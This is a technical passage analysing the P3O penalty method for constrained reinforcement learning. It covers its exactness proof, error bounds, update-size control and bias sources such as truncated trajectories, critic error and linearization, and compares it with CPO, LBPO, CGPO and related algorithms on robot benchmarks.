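$$f(\pi)=-(1-\gamma)\big(J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_k)\big),\qquad g_i(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected discounted reward. A lower $f$ means more reward, and a positive $g_i$ means that the policy breaks limit $i$. The factor $1-\gamma$ rescales discounted totals to a cost or reward per step. At $\gamma=0.99$, an expected cost of 5 above the limit gives $g_i=0.05$. The constrained problem is to minimize $f$ while keeping every $g_i$ at or below zero. P3O minimizes this instead:

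$$P(\pi)=f(\pi)+\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,g_i(\pi)\big).$$

The penalty is zero for a policy within its limits. Beyond a limit, it grows in proportion to the violation, at a rate set by the penalty factor $\kappa$.

A toy example shows how large $\kappa$ must be for the penalized problem to have the same solution as the constrained one. A delivery robot takes a shortcut through a hazard area on a fraction $x$ of its trips. It earns a reward of $3x$, and the limit is $x\le0.2$. The penalized objective is $3x-\kappa\max(0,x-0.2)$. If $\kappa=2$, each unit of $x$ beyond the limit adds 3 to the reward and only 2 to the penalty, so the best choice is to take the shortcut on every trip. If $\kappa=4$, the best choice is $x=0.2$, which also solves the constrained problem. The break-even value, 3, is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is how much more reward the best policy could earn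 per unit increase in the limit.

A penalty is exact if it reproduces the constrained solution at some finite $\kappa$. A squared penalty, $\kappa(x-0.2)^2$, is not exact here, because it is almost flat near the limit and a small enough violation always adds more reward than penalty. The optimum is $x=0.2+1.5/\kappa$, or 0.275 at $\kappa=20$. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) note in *CSPO* that smooth penalties typically need $\kappa$ to go to infinity, and that even penalties with a kink, like P3O's, are exact only under extra regularity conditions.

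### How large the multiplier can be

The exactness theorem requires $\kappa$ to be at least as large as the largest of the $m$ multipliers, which nobody knows in advance. For convex problems there is a simple upper limit. If the safest policy's expected cost lies $\zeta$ below the limit (the Slater constant), then with a single constraint

$$\lambda\le\frac{J_R(\pi_{\text{best}})-J_R(\pi_{\text{safest}})}{\zeta},$$

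where $\pi_{\text{best}}$ is the best policy that meets the limit. Suppose the safest policy earns 50 less than the best permitted one. If its cost is 10 below the limit, the multiplier is at most 5 and $\kappa=20$ is enough. If its cost is only 1 below, the multiplier could be as high as 50.

Zhang and colleagues give two ways to set $\kappa$. Their printed algorithm multiplies it by a constant factor at every gradient step, up to a cap. The listed settings for their experiments keep it at 20, and they normalize the advantages so that this value works across tasks, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Normalization changes the weight of cost relative to reward, so the penalty factor in the original units becomes $20\,\sigma_R/\sigma_C$, where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages. If reward advantages vary ten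 times as much as cost advantages, the effective factor is 200, and in the opposite case it is 2.

Normalizing the cost advantage must also not change the constraint's limit. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), which trains a walking robot with P3O, corrects for this by making the violation term the normalized cost advantage plus $\big[(1-\gamma)(J_C-d)+\mu_C\big]/\sigma_C$, where $\mu_C$ is the mean that the normalization subtracted. The paper gives each constraint its own $\kappa$ as a tunable hyperparameter and doesn't estimate the multipliers. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate them for their tasks either, so it is unknown whether their $\kappa$ of 20 met the theorem's condition.

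### The exactness proof

Let $\bar\pi$ be the best policy within the limits and $\bar\lambda_i$ its multipliers. For any other policy $\pi$, the proof runs

$$\begin{aligned}P(\pi)&\ge f(\pi)+\sum_i\bar\lambda_i\max\big(0,g_i(\pi)\big)\\&\ge f(\pi)+\sum_i\bar\lambda_i\,g_i(\pi)\\&\ge f(\bar\pi)+\sum_i\bar\lambda_i\,g_i(\bar\pi)\\&=f(\bar\pi)=P(\bar\pi).\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $\kappa$ is at least as large as every multiplier, and the second because $\max(0,g)$ is never smaller than $g$. The third line assumes that $\bar\pi$ minimizes the Lagrangian, $f+\sum_i\bar\lambda_ig_i$, over all policies. The last line follows from complementary slackness. A constraint has a positive multiplier only if $\bar\pi$ is exactly at the constraint's limit, so every product $\bar\lambda_ig_i(\bar\pi)$ is zero. Therefore, no policy has a lower value of $P$ than $\bar\pi$.

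The proof must also rule out a tie with some policy that breaks the limits. Zhang and colleagues argue by contradiction, but no contradiction arises when $\kappa$ equals the largest multiplier. For the delivery robot with $\kappa=3$, every $x$ from 0.2 to 1 scores 0.6. So $\kappa$ must be strictly larger than the largest multiplier. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove the theorem with this stricter condition for convex problems in which some point lies strictly inside the limit.

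A strict inequality is easy to add, but the assumption about the Lagrangian is harder to repair. Zhang and colleagues justify it with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for a constrained optimum. For a smooth problem, these conditions imply only that the Lagrangian's gradient is zero at $\bar\pi$. A zero gradient guarantees a global minimum if the problem is convex, but a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the Lagrangian can be much lower elsewhere.

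Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, earns a reward of $25\theta^2$, and must keep $\theta\le0.2$. The reward's slope at the limit is 10, so the multiplier is 10, and $\kappa=20$ is twice what the theorem requires. Yet the penalized reward is 1 at $\theta=0.2$ and $25-20\times0.8=9$ at $\theta=1$. The policy with $\theta=1$, which violates the constraint most, has the highest penalized reward until $\kappa$ exceeds 30. At $\kappa=20$ the penalty is exact only locally. Gradient descent that starts below the limit would still stop at 0.2, because a small step beyond it adds more penalty than reward.

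The assumption is better justified when the policy can take any form. With finitely many states and actions, a CMDP is a linear program in the share of time spent on each state-action pair, as Milosevic and colleagues recall, and is therefore convex. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) studies problems with this hidden convexity, meaning that they become convex after a change of variables, and finds the exact penalty better suited to analyzing the non-smooth cases. But a network of fixed size can't represent every policy, and it may represent two policies without being able to represent the mixture of them that the convexity argument needs.

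### The error theorem, line by line

Like CPO, P3O has no data from the new policy's states. It therefore minimizes $P_k$, a version of the penalized objective with the old policy's state distribution $d^{\pi_k}$ in place of $d^{\pi}$. Let $f_k$ and $g_{i,k}$ be the corresponding versions of $f$ and $g_i$. Apart from the factor $1-\gamma$, $g_{i,k}$ is CPO's surrogate cost minus the limit.

Write $\varepsilon_{C_i}$ for the maximum $\varepsilon_C$ of CPO's bound, taken for cost $i$, and $\varepsilon_R$ for its counterpart for reward. If $\delta$ is the update's average KL divergence, then

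$$\begin{aligned}|P(\pi)-P_k(\pi)|&\le|f-f_k|+\kappa\sum_i\big|\max(0,g_i)-\max(0,g_{i,k})\big|\\&\le|f-f_k|+\kappa\sum_i|g_i-g_{i,k}|\\&\le\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_R+\kappa\sum_i\varepsilon_{C_i}\Big)\\&\le(1+\kappa m)\,\frac{\gamma\,\|\varepsilon\|\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}.\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the triangle inequality. The second holds because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The third applies CPO's inequality to the reward and to each cost. It has one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ where CPO's bound has two, because $f$ and $g_i$ already contain the factor $1-\gamma$. The last line replaces every maximum with the largest of them, $\|\varepsilon\|$.

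Zhang and colleagues summarize the result as $O(\kappa m\sqrt\delta)$. In the running example, with $\kappa=20$, $m=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the expression in brackets equals 2, but the notation leaves out the unknown $\|\varepsilon\|$ and a factor of about 140 that comes mostly from $1/(1-\gamma)$. The full bound is $294\,\|\varepsilon\|$, or $574\,\|\varepsilon\|$ with two constraints. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, $P$ varies by at most 21 over all possible policies, so the bound for one constraint is vacuous once $\|\varepsilon\|$ passes 0.071, the same threshold as for CPO.

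### Where the number of trajectories would enter

The abstract mentions sample trajectories, but $N$ does not appear in any of the four lines because $P$ and $P_k$ are both exact expectations. The bound is therefore $294\,\|\varepsilon\|$ however many trajectories the algorithm collects per update. It covers only the error from replacing one state distribution with another.

The algorithm actually minimizes an estimate $\hat P_k$ computed from $N$ trajectories. Its total error satisfies

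$$|P-\hat P_k|\le|P-P_k|+|P_k-\hat P_k|,$$

and the theorem leaves the last term open. That term contains sampling error and bias, and $\kappa$ multiplies the part that comes from the costs. Belouadah and colleagues criticize P3O on this ground, arguing that large penalty factors can amplify errors in the estimated gradient.

The kink in the penalty causes another problem, because the sign of a noisy estimate determines whether the penalty is on or off. Policy B from the first section has a true cost of 25, so with a limit of 20 the penalty should always be on. But in the 47% of batches that contain no bad episode, the penalty is off at the start of the update and the gradient depends only on reward. In the other batches, the estimated violation is 13 or more, while the true violation is 5. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* attributes the bias of penalty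 gradients to the way they combine an estimate of the constraint's value with an estimate of its slope, which generally require separate estimators.

Near the limit, noise also shifts the cost at which training settles. In a rough calculation, assuming one gradient step per batch and noise independent of the gradient, training settles where $\kappa$ times the share of batches with an active penalty equals the multiplier. With $\kappa=20$ and a multiplier of 1, that share is 5%. If the noise is roughly normal, the true cost then settles below the limit by about 1.6 times the typical sampling error of a batch. With a multiplier of 15, the share is 75% and the cost settles above the limit, even though $\kappa$ exceeds the multiplier as the theorem requires.

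### From an objective error to a broken limit

Zhang and colleagues bound the error in the objective but don't work out how far the new policy can exceed its cost limit, though the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let $\hat\pi$ minimize $P_k$ within the trust region, and let $\bar\pi$ now be the best policy in the trust region that meets every limit. Suppose that $|P-P_k|\le E$ holds for both of them. Then

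$$P(\hat\pi)\le P_k(\hat\pi)+E\le P_k(\bar\pi)+E\le P(\bar\pi)+2E=f(\bar\pi)+2E.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ minimizes $P_k$, and the equality because $\bar\pi$ incurs no penalty. Write $V=\sum_i\max(0,g_i(\hat\pi))$ for the total scaled violation, so that $P(\hat\pi)=f(\hat\pi)+\kappa V$. If $\bar\pi$ minimizes the Lagrangian over the trust region, as in the exactness proof, then $f(\bar\pi)\le f(\hat\pi)+\lambda_{\max}V$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier. Combining the two gives, for $\kappa>\lambda_{\max}$,

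$$V\le\frac{2E}{\kappa-\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Because $E$ itself grows with $\kappa$, the ratio stays finite. As $\kappa$ goes to infinity, the bound on $V$ approaches $2m\gamma\|\varepsilon\|\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$. For the running example with a multiplier of 1, dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the permitted excess in discounted cost:

| Penalty factor $\kappa$ | Objective error $E$ | Permitted excess over the limit |
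|---|---|---|
| 2 | $42\,\|\varepsilon\|$ | $8{,}400\,\|\varepsilon\|$ |
| 20 | $294\,\|\varepsilon\|$ | $3{,}100\,\|\varepsilon\|$ |
| 200 | $2{,}814\,\|\varepsilon\|$ | $2{,}800\,\|\varepsilon\|$ |

A larger penalty factor $\kappa$ therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee on cost, although the error in the objective grows almost in proportion to $\kappa$. The guarantee on reward does weaken, because the same chain of inequalities gives $f(\hat\pi)\le f(\bar\pi)+2E$, so the update may lose more reward as $\kappa$ grows. This fits Zhang and colleagues' warning that too large a $\kappa$ hurts performance.

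Applying exactness to $P_k$ instead of $P$ shortens the argument and halves the permitted excess. If $\kappa$ exceeds the multipliers of the problem with the old policy's states, $\hat\pi$ meets the surrogate constraint exactly. It then also solves CPO's idealized update, so CPO's bound of about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon_C$ applies. The convexity assumption is easier to defend here because $f_k$ and $g_{i,k}$ are linear in the action probabilities, though still not in a network's parameters.

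Both arguments apply only when the trust region contains a policy that meets the relevant limit, and after a large violation it may not. CPO then switches to its recovery step, while P3O keeps minimizing the same objective. P3O is therefore simpler to run from an unsafe starting policy, but neither algorithm's bound covers these updates.

### What keeps the update small

The theorem takes $\delta$ as given. P3O has no constraint that fixes it and relies on clipping, a device from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the unconstrained method it extends. Let $r=\pi(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$ be the ratio of the new probability of a sampled action to the old one. The cost part of the loss uses

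$$\max\big(r\,A_C,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,0.8,1.2)\,A_C\big),$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with its nearest end. For a dangerous action, with $A_C>0$, the loss falls as $r$ falls, until $r$ reaches 0.8. Below that the expression stays at $0.8A_C$ and its gradient is zero.

Clipping removes the incentive to move a sample's ratio further out of range, but it doesn't bring the ratio back. All samples share the same network, so a step that lowers the loss on one sample can push another sample's ratio well below 0.8. A batch also usually contains only one action for each visited state, and clipping does not apply to the other actions. Even if every ratio stayed within the range, the KL divergence could exceed the trust region's limit $\delta$. For example, if a car's probability of braking rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the ratios are 1.2 for braking and 0.8 for not braking,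 and the KL divergence is 0.020, twice the usual $\delta$.

P3O therefore estimates the average KL divergence after each gradient step and ends the update if the estimate leaves the range from 0 to 0.01. This stopping rule monitors the quantity in the theorem directly, but the divergence can still exceed 0.01 for two reasons. First, the printed algorithm keeps the step that took the estimate out of the range, whereas CPO's line search shortens such a step. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so if ten equal steps bring it to just under 0.01, the eleventh takes it to about 0.012. Second, the estimate comes from the batch, so the true average may be higher.

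Not every method derived from P3O keeps the rule. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, include a KL test in their pseudocode but explain that in practice they use PPO's clipping instead. Their error bound still contains $\delta$, which their implementation neither sets nor checks.

### The original experiments

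Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three other algorithms, using five random seeds for each. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its penalty during training, and FOCOPS solves for an ideal policy and then fits the network to it. The paper labels the ± figures 95% confidence intervals, and they reflect variation between training runs.

| | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
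|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.92 ± 11.67 | 46.18 ± 7.49 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.45 ± 26.32 | 57.66 ± 9.42 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.82 ± 52.12 | 27.71 ± 7.33 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.08 ± 19.87 | 34.50 ± 11.21 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O earned the most reward in both tasks and came closer to the limits than CPO did, which is good evidence for the algorithm on these two tasks. But its average cost in PointGather was slightly above the limit, so the results don't support the paper's claim that P3O "satisfies the hard constraint". PointGather is also an easier test than it looks, because its reward function already subtracts 1 for each bomb, which gives even an unconstrained agent some reason to avoid them.

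The paper suggests that CPO's violations may come from its linear approximation. The comparison can't confirm this because the two algorithms also differ in several ways besides that approximation, including how they limit each step.

These results hardly test the error theorem. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure $\|\varepsilon\|$ or the gap between $P$ and $P_k$, and at these settings almost any cost in the table would be consistent with the bound. A direct test would compare the surrogate cost predicted for each new policy with the average cost in the next batch, which P3O collects anyway. The difference would include sampling error and bias, but averaging it over many updates would reduce the sampling error.

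The experiments give the exactness theorem some indirect support. Results were stable over a wide range of $\kappa$, as one would expect if most of that range lay above the multiplier. The P3O paper also reports AntCircle policies trained under several cost limits. The slope of final reward against the limit would give a rough estimate of the multiplier, but the paper doesn't estimate it this way.

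In a navigation task with two constraints, the cost limits were 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. Penalizing only one cost left the other uncontrolled. Penalizing both brought both within their limits by the end of training, even though adding the second constraint nearly doubles the theoretical error.

### Later tests and revisions

Later papers' results are more consistent on P3O's ability to approach a positive cost limit than on its reward. Belouadah and colleagues retested P3O with $\kappa=20$ and five seeds. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, P3O's cost was 24.4 ± 1.7 against a limit of 25. P3O earned a reward of 1,255, while their own method earned 1,692 with a cost of 7.1.

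Hazra and colleagues also report suboptimal rewards for P3O in speed-limited tasks. They attribute this to the abrupt change in gradient at the limit, which occurs because the penalty applies only after a violation. Their algorithm, IP3O, uses a smooth penalty that also rewards the agent for staying below the limit. They state that this penalty also gives the constrained solution when the penalty factor is at least as large as the multiplier.

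The delivery robot is a counterexample to the proof that IP3O is exact. With a penalty factor of 4 and its curve's parameter at 0.5, IP3O's best choice is $x=0.056$ instead of 0.2, and the reward falls from 0.6 to 0.17. The proof fails just below the limit, where the bonus for extra safety is larger than the reward lost. IP3O may still be the better choice in practice, because the bonus creates a safety margin. Its error bound has the same form as P3O's, with an added term for the new curve, and also doesn't include the sample size.

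C3PO, a method by Milosevic and colleagues, keeps the kink but moves it so that each update can use only a fraction $w$ of the remaining cost budget. Setting $w=1$ gives P3O. They used $w=0.05$, so for a policy 10 below its limit, the planned cost increase in one update is at most 0.5. They report that C3PO earned more reward and adhered more tightly to the limits than earlier penalty methods. However, it still exceeded the limit of 25 on the PointGoal task, where its final cost was 37.9, compared with 15.0 on Ant, which had the same limit.

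*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) instead trains a small network to set the shape of the penalty, which Belouadah and colleagues describe as a weighted mix of a linear and a quadratic term. Only the linear term has a nonzero slope at the constraint limit, so for a finite penalty factor, that term alone determines whether the penalty is exact.

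*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) provides the hardest test by setting the cost limit to zero. Costs can't be negative, so no policy can have a cost below this limit, and the upper bound on the multiplier no longer applies. The true violation is also never negative, so the penalty never switches off. P3O then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty of $\kappa$ per unit of cost, the approach that constrained methods were meant to replace.

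With $\kappa=10$ and five seeds, P3O earned the highest reward of the 11 methods tested on Swimmer, at an average cost of 0.22. On the harder navigation tasks, its cost was 36 ± 18 (Point Goal) and 40 ± 17 (Car Goal). About 64% of the Point Goal episodes had no cost at all, so the rest must have averaged around 100. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on these tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to sparse cost signals and to noise in gradients estimated from finite samples.

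## Errors from truncated trajectories, learned critics and linearization

More episodes reduce noise, but they don't reduce an error that shifts every episode's estimate in the same direction. Such errors arise when a trajectory is cut off while costs are still accruing, when the discount factor doesn't match the safety limit, when a learned critic is inaccurate, and when an algorithm approximates a nonlinear function with a linear one.

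### Costs after the last step

The discounted cost $J_C$ is a sum over infinitely many steps, while a simulator stops after $T$ of them. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the sum loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma^T c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the loss is at most 0.004 for $T=1{,}000$ but 36.6 for $T=100$. With CPO's $\gamma$ of 0.995, the loss can reach 1.3 even for $T=1{,}000$. Costs are never negative here, so truncation always makes a policy look safer than it is.

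The figure of 0.004 applies only to the start of the episode. A critic needs a training target for every state, and a state at step 950 has only 50 recorded steps after it, so its target can be too low by up to 60. The P3O algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published fits its cost critic to these truncated sums. For a robot that incurs costs at a constant rate, the average target is about 10% too low with 1,000-step episodes and 63% too low with 100-step episodes. The usual remedy is bootstrapping, which fills in the missing costs with the critic's own prediction for the last recorded state. This replaces the truncation error with the critic's error at that state.

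Some tasks end at step $T$, so a trajectory that stops there omits no cost. But the remaining cost then depends on the time left, which most critics don't receive as an input. For this reason, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) add the step number to the critic's input in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*.

### A discounted limit on an episode's cost

As the first section showed, a limit of 25 is much looser for the discounted cost than for the episode cost. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.05 per step has a discounted cost of 5, well within the limit, but an episode cost of 50, twice the limit. Because discounting gives late costs so little weight, the discounted limit would have to be about 0.001 to guarantee an episode cost below 25 regardless of when the costs occur.

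The CPO and P3O papers both define the constraint through the discounted cost, but judging by the published results, the code most likely compares the episode cost with the limit. In Zhang and colleagues' AntCircle comparison, the limit was 50, and the four algorithms finished with episode costs between 28 and 58. If the code had compared the discounted cost with 50, the constraint would have had no effect until the robot spent about half its steps outside the safe region, for an episode cost near 500.

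Measuring the current policy's cost as an undiscounted total fits the benchmark better, but the predicted change, $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}[A_C]$, is still discounted. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, episodes last 1000 steps, the current episode cost is 20 and the limit is 25. The constraint then allows an update that raises the discounted cost by 5. If the increase is even over time, that is 0.05 per step or 50 per episode, and the new policy costs 70. P3O's printed loss multiplies the remaining budget by $1-\gamma$. Dividing the budget by the episode length instead would fix the problem for evenly spread costs, but not for costs that arrive late in the episode.

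Dai and colleagues tested this combination of an undiscounted total and a discounted change on a toy task. An agent moves along a line for 100 steps, the cost at each point follows a wavy curve, and the total cost must stay below 8. They made updates of the same small size and, after each one, divided the error in the predicted change by the actual change. The relative error of CPO's surrogate sometimes exceeded 1, which made it less accurate than predicting no change, since that would give a relative error of exactly 1.

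Their alternative differentiates the episode's total cost through the simulator's equations, which captures the effect of each action on all later positions. Its errors were much smaller, both in the toy task and for a simulated running robot. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the error comes from the discount, because the other method also uses sampled advantages instead of the simulator's equations.

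Another experiment in the paper suggests that noise is a large part of the error. Dai and colleagues compared gradients from the simulator's equations with gradients from sampled actions, using formulas without discounting. On 100-step trajectories, the average relative error was between 0.001 and 0.04 for the simulator's equations, depending on the size of the update, and between 36 and 202 for sampled actions. Noise is a better explanation for this gap than the one they give, which is that the sampled version fails to capture how a policy change alters the states visited. The sampled formula is unbiased, so it does capture those changes on average, and more trajectories would reduce the noise.

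### How a critic's error enters the advantage

Let $\hat V$ be the cost critic and $e(s)=\hat V(s)-V_C^\pi(s)$ its error in state $s$. Each recorded step gives a rough estimate of the cost advantage,

$$u_t=c_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these estimates over the following steps with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,u_{t+l}.$$

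The parameter $\lambda$ (not a Lagrange multiplier here) sets how far the estimate relies on observed costs. At $\lambda=0$ it uses one observed cost and then the critic. At $\lambda=1$ it uses every observed cost, and the critic only provides the baseline $\hat V(s_t)$. A common choice is 0.95. Substituting $\hat V=V_C^\pi+e$ gives the bias for a particular state and action:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t]-A_C^\pi(s_t,a_t)=-e(s_t)+\gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+l+1})].$$

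The term $-e(s_t)$ is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action looks safest, but the sum does because different actions lead to different states.

Suppose the critic's cost predictions are 10 too low throughout a hazardous area and correct elsewhere. At $\lambda=0$, the estimated cost of an action that leads into the area is 9.9 too low. At $\lambda=0.95$, the error is only 0.5 if the agent leaves after one step, but 5.9 if it stays for 20. GAE therefore protects well against an error in an isolated state, but much less against an error over a whole region. Setting $\lambda=1$ removes the sum but makes the estimates noisier.

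CPO's theorem still holds when the critic is inaccurate, because Achiam and colleagues proved it for any function in place of the value function. But $\varepsilon_C$ is larger because it must also cover the critic's error. At $\lambda=0$, a critic that is off by up to 0.1 can raise $\varepsilon_C$ by 0.199. In the running example, where the largest possible cost is 100, that adds about 280 to the permitted excess.

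Critics are less accurate when costs are sparse. Wagner and colleagues point out that in the navigation tasks the robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so near misses provide almost no feedback. Most of the critic's training targets are therefore zero. Policy B from the first section, which has one bad episode in 40, produces no bad episodes in 47% of batches. A critic trained only on such a batch learns to predict zero everywhere. The measured average cost is also zero, so comparing it with the critic's prediction does not reveal that both are wrong.

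Wagner and colleagues also trained their algorithm, SB-TRPO, with and without critics. Its main setting, the safety bias, is the fraction of the largest possible cost reduction that each update must achieve. With the safety bias at 0.75, 66% of Car Goal episodes were free of violations without critics, compared with 40% with critics and $\lambda=0.95$. However, the reward from violation-free episodes was four times as high with critics. The critics thus shifted the balance toward reward, but raising the safety bias to 0.80 brought the share of violation-free episodes back up to 62%. Each update took about 30 times as much computing time with critics as without.

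*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) varied the number of samples used to train the cost critic. In its test, a point starts at the origin and makes ten small, noisy moves. The reward and the cost both equal the point's distance from the origin, so raising the reward also raises the cost, which has a limit of 2. The paper counted violations over 100 rounds of training, averaged over five seeds. CPO's violations rose quickly as the number of samples fell. This confirms that CPO is sensitive to errors in the critic, but smaller samples increase both the noise and the bias, and the test can't separate them.

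### Why cost critics tend to be too low

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* reports that cost critics' predictions were consistently too low during training in several environments. Such errors don't offset each other, as errors split evenly between too high and too low partly would. The paper compares the predictions with averages over 1,000 episodes of the current policy, both for CPO and for PID Lagrangian, a method that adjusts its penalty with a feedback controller.

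The paper's explanation starts with algorithms that look for the action with the lowest cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lower of the two estimates averages 9.4, and the lowest of ten such estimates averages 8.5. Each action's error averages zero, but the minimum is too low on average, and bootstrapping passes this underestimate back to earlier states.

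This account fits Q-learning, where the critic's training target includes the minimum. It fits CPO less well, because CPO's critic predicts the current policy's average cost and takes no minimum. The paper extends the argument to CPO by noting that policy updates favor actions whose estimated cost is too low. That is plausible for the first estimate after an update, but the next batch comes from the new policy and should correct the error. Truncated targets and sparse costs would also produce low predictions, and the measurements don't separate these causes.

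### The error of a straight line

CPO replaces the surrogate with its tangent at the current parameters $\theta$. The surrogate and the true cost have the same gradient there, so the tangent is a linear approximation to both. For a step $\Delta$, Taylor's theorem gives the error exactly:

$$J_C(\theta+\Delta)=J_C(\theta)+\Delta^T\nabla J_C(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\Delta^T\nabla^2J_C(\theta+t\Delta)\,\Delta$$

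for some $t$ between 0 and 1. If the curvature along the step never exceeds $M$, the last term is at most $\tfrac12M\|\Delta\|^2$. Halving the step cuts this remainder to a quarter and the predicted change to a half, so the relative error also falls by half.

The remainder matters most when the policy is already close to its limit, when the gradient is nearly zero, or when the step changes the probability of a rare action. The two-state machine from the section on CPO illustrates the last case. Suppose a network sets the breaking probability to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Raising this probability from 0.01 to 0.02 moves $\theta$ from −4.60 to −3.89, but a linear approximation at the starting point gives only 0.017.

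| Expected cost of the new policy | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.53 | 66.4 |
| Surrogate | 1.58 | 74.7 |
| Linear prediction | 1.35 | 67.2 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, the linear prediction underestimates the increase in cost by a quarter. CPO's line search would detect this error because it evaluates the surrogate itself. At $\gamma=0.99$, the linear prediction is more accurate than the surrogate, but only because two errors of about 8 nearly cancel. P3O avoids this form of linearization error because it recomputes the gradient after every small step.

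Wagner and colleagues measured the linearization error in SB-TRPO by comparing predicted with actual changes in the surrogate. Their histograms show that the linear prediction was accurate for cost and too low for reward. The quadratic formula overestimated the KL divergence, which makes the steps smaller than necessary. These results are good evidence that linearization is a minor problem at the usual step sizes. But the predicted and actual changes were computed from the same samples and the same surrogate, so the histograms don't measure sampling error, critic error or policy-change error.

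Dai and colleagues use the remainder as a worst-case bound for their algorithm, CGPO. If the squared length of each step is at most $r$, the new cost exceeds the limit by at most $\tfrac12Mr$. The bound has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and it also covers the policy-change error, because CGPO expands the true cost rather than the surrogate. But it has the same weakness as CPO's bound, since $M$ is unknown, and it assumes exact gradients.

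CGPO relies on feedback instead of $M$. After each update, it compares the error of its last prediction with the distance between the measured cost and the limit, and shrinks $r$ by 20% if the error is too large for that distance. On a simulated four-legged robot, 6.4% of CGPO's updates near the limit broke the constraint, compared with 24.6% for CPO. Part of this advantage comes from access to the simulator's equations, which are not available for a real robot. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the equations with a learned model of the environment, but such a model has its own biases.

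### Stricter limits and pessimistic critics

The simplest way to protect against underestimating the cost is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. If the margin between the two limits is small, this lowers the reward by roughly the margin times the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, training with a limit of 20 instead of 25 lowers the reward by about 25.

Wagner and colleagues tested two cost limits and found that the stricter limit's effect on reward varied. They counted reward only from episodes without violations. When they lowered CPO's limit from 15 to 0 on Car Circle, the share of violation-free episodes rose from 54% to 99%, and the reward fell from 8.3 to 0.96. On Point Goal, the share rose from 69% to 86%, and the reward fell from 0.29 to −1.3. But TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training, improved on both measures in Car Circle.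 Its share of violation-free episodes rose from 44% to 81%, and its reward rose from 6.8 to 11.

Sikchi and colleagues' method, LBPO, builds in a margin that depends on how far the policy's cost is below the limit. In theory, each action's cost may exceed that of the current policy's action in the same state by at most $(1-\gamma)(d-J_C)$. If the policy's cost is 5 below the limit and $\gamma=0.99$, this allowance is 0.05, far less than a typical critic's error. LBPO therefore adds a barrier, a penalty that goes to infinity as an action's extra cost approaches the allowance. In practice, the update uses only the barrier's gradient at the current policy, where it equals the gradient of an ordinary cost penalty with coefficient $\beta/[(1-\gamma)(d-J_C)]$. The designer chooses $\beta$, and the coefficient grows as the policy's cost nears the limit.

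The averages below cover the paper's eight tasks with the two simpler robots. Reward is relative to PPO, which ignores the constraint. BACKTRACK is a deliberately crude baseline that maximizes reward while the last measured cost is within the limit and minimizes cost otherwise.

| Method | Share of policies during training that broke the limit | Final reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 55% | 0.21 |
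| BACKTRACK | 68% | 0.45 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 0.47 |
| LBPO | 6% | 0.38 |

LBPO obtained about a fifth less reward than PPO-Lagrangian and had far fewer violations. BACKTRACK does not predict the next policy's cost, yet it broke the limit only somewhat more often than CPO and obtained twice the reward. Sikchi and colleagues conclude from this that CPO's safety comes mostly from its recovery steps rather than its constrained updates.

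A uniform margin treats familiar and unfamiliar states alike. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* instead proposes storing recently visited unsafe states and adding cost to states that resemble them. The added cost shrinks when the critic's predictions are too high. The method brought the measured bias close to zero and reduced violations. Replacing the added cost with a constant lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A likely reason is that a constant doesn't distinguish dangerous states from safe ones.

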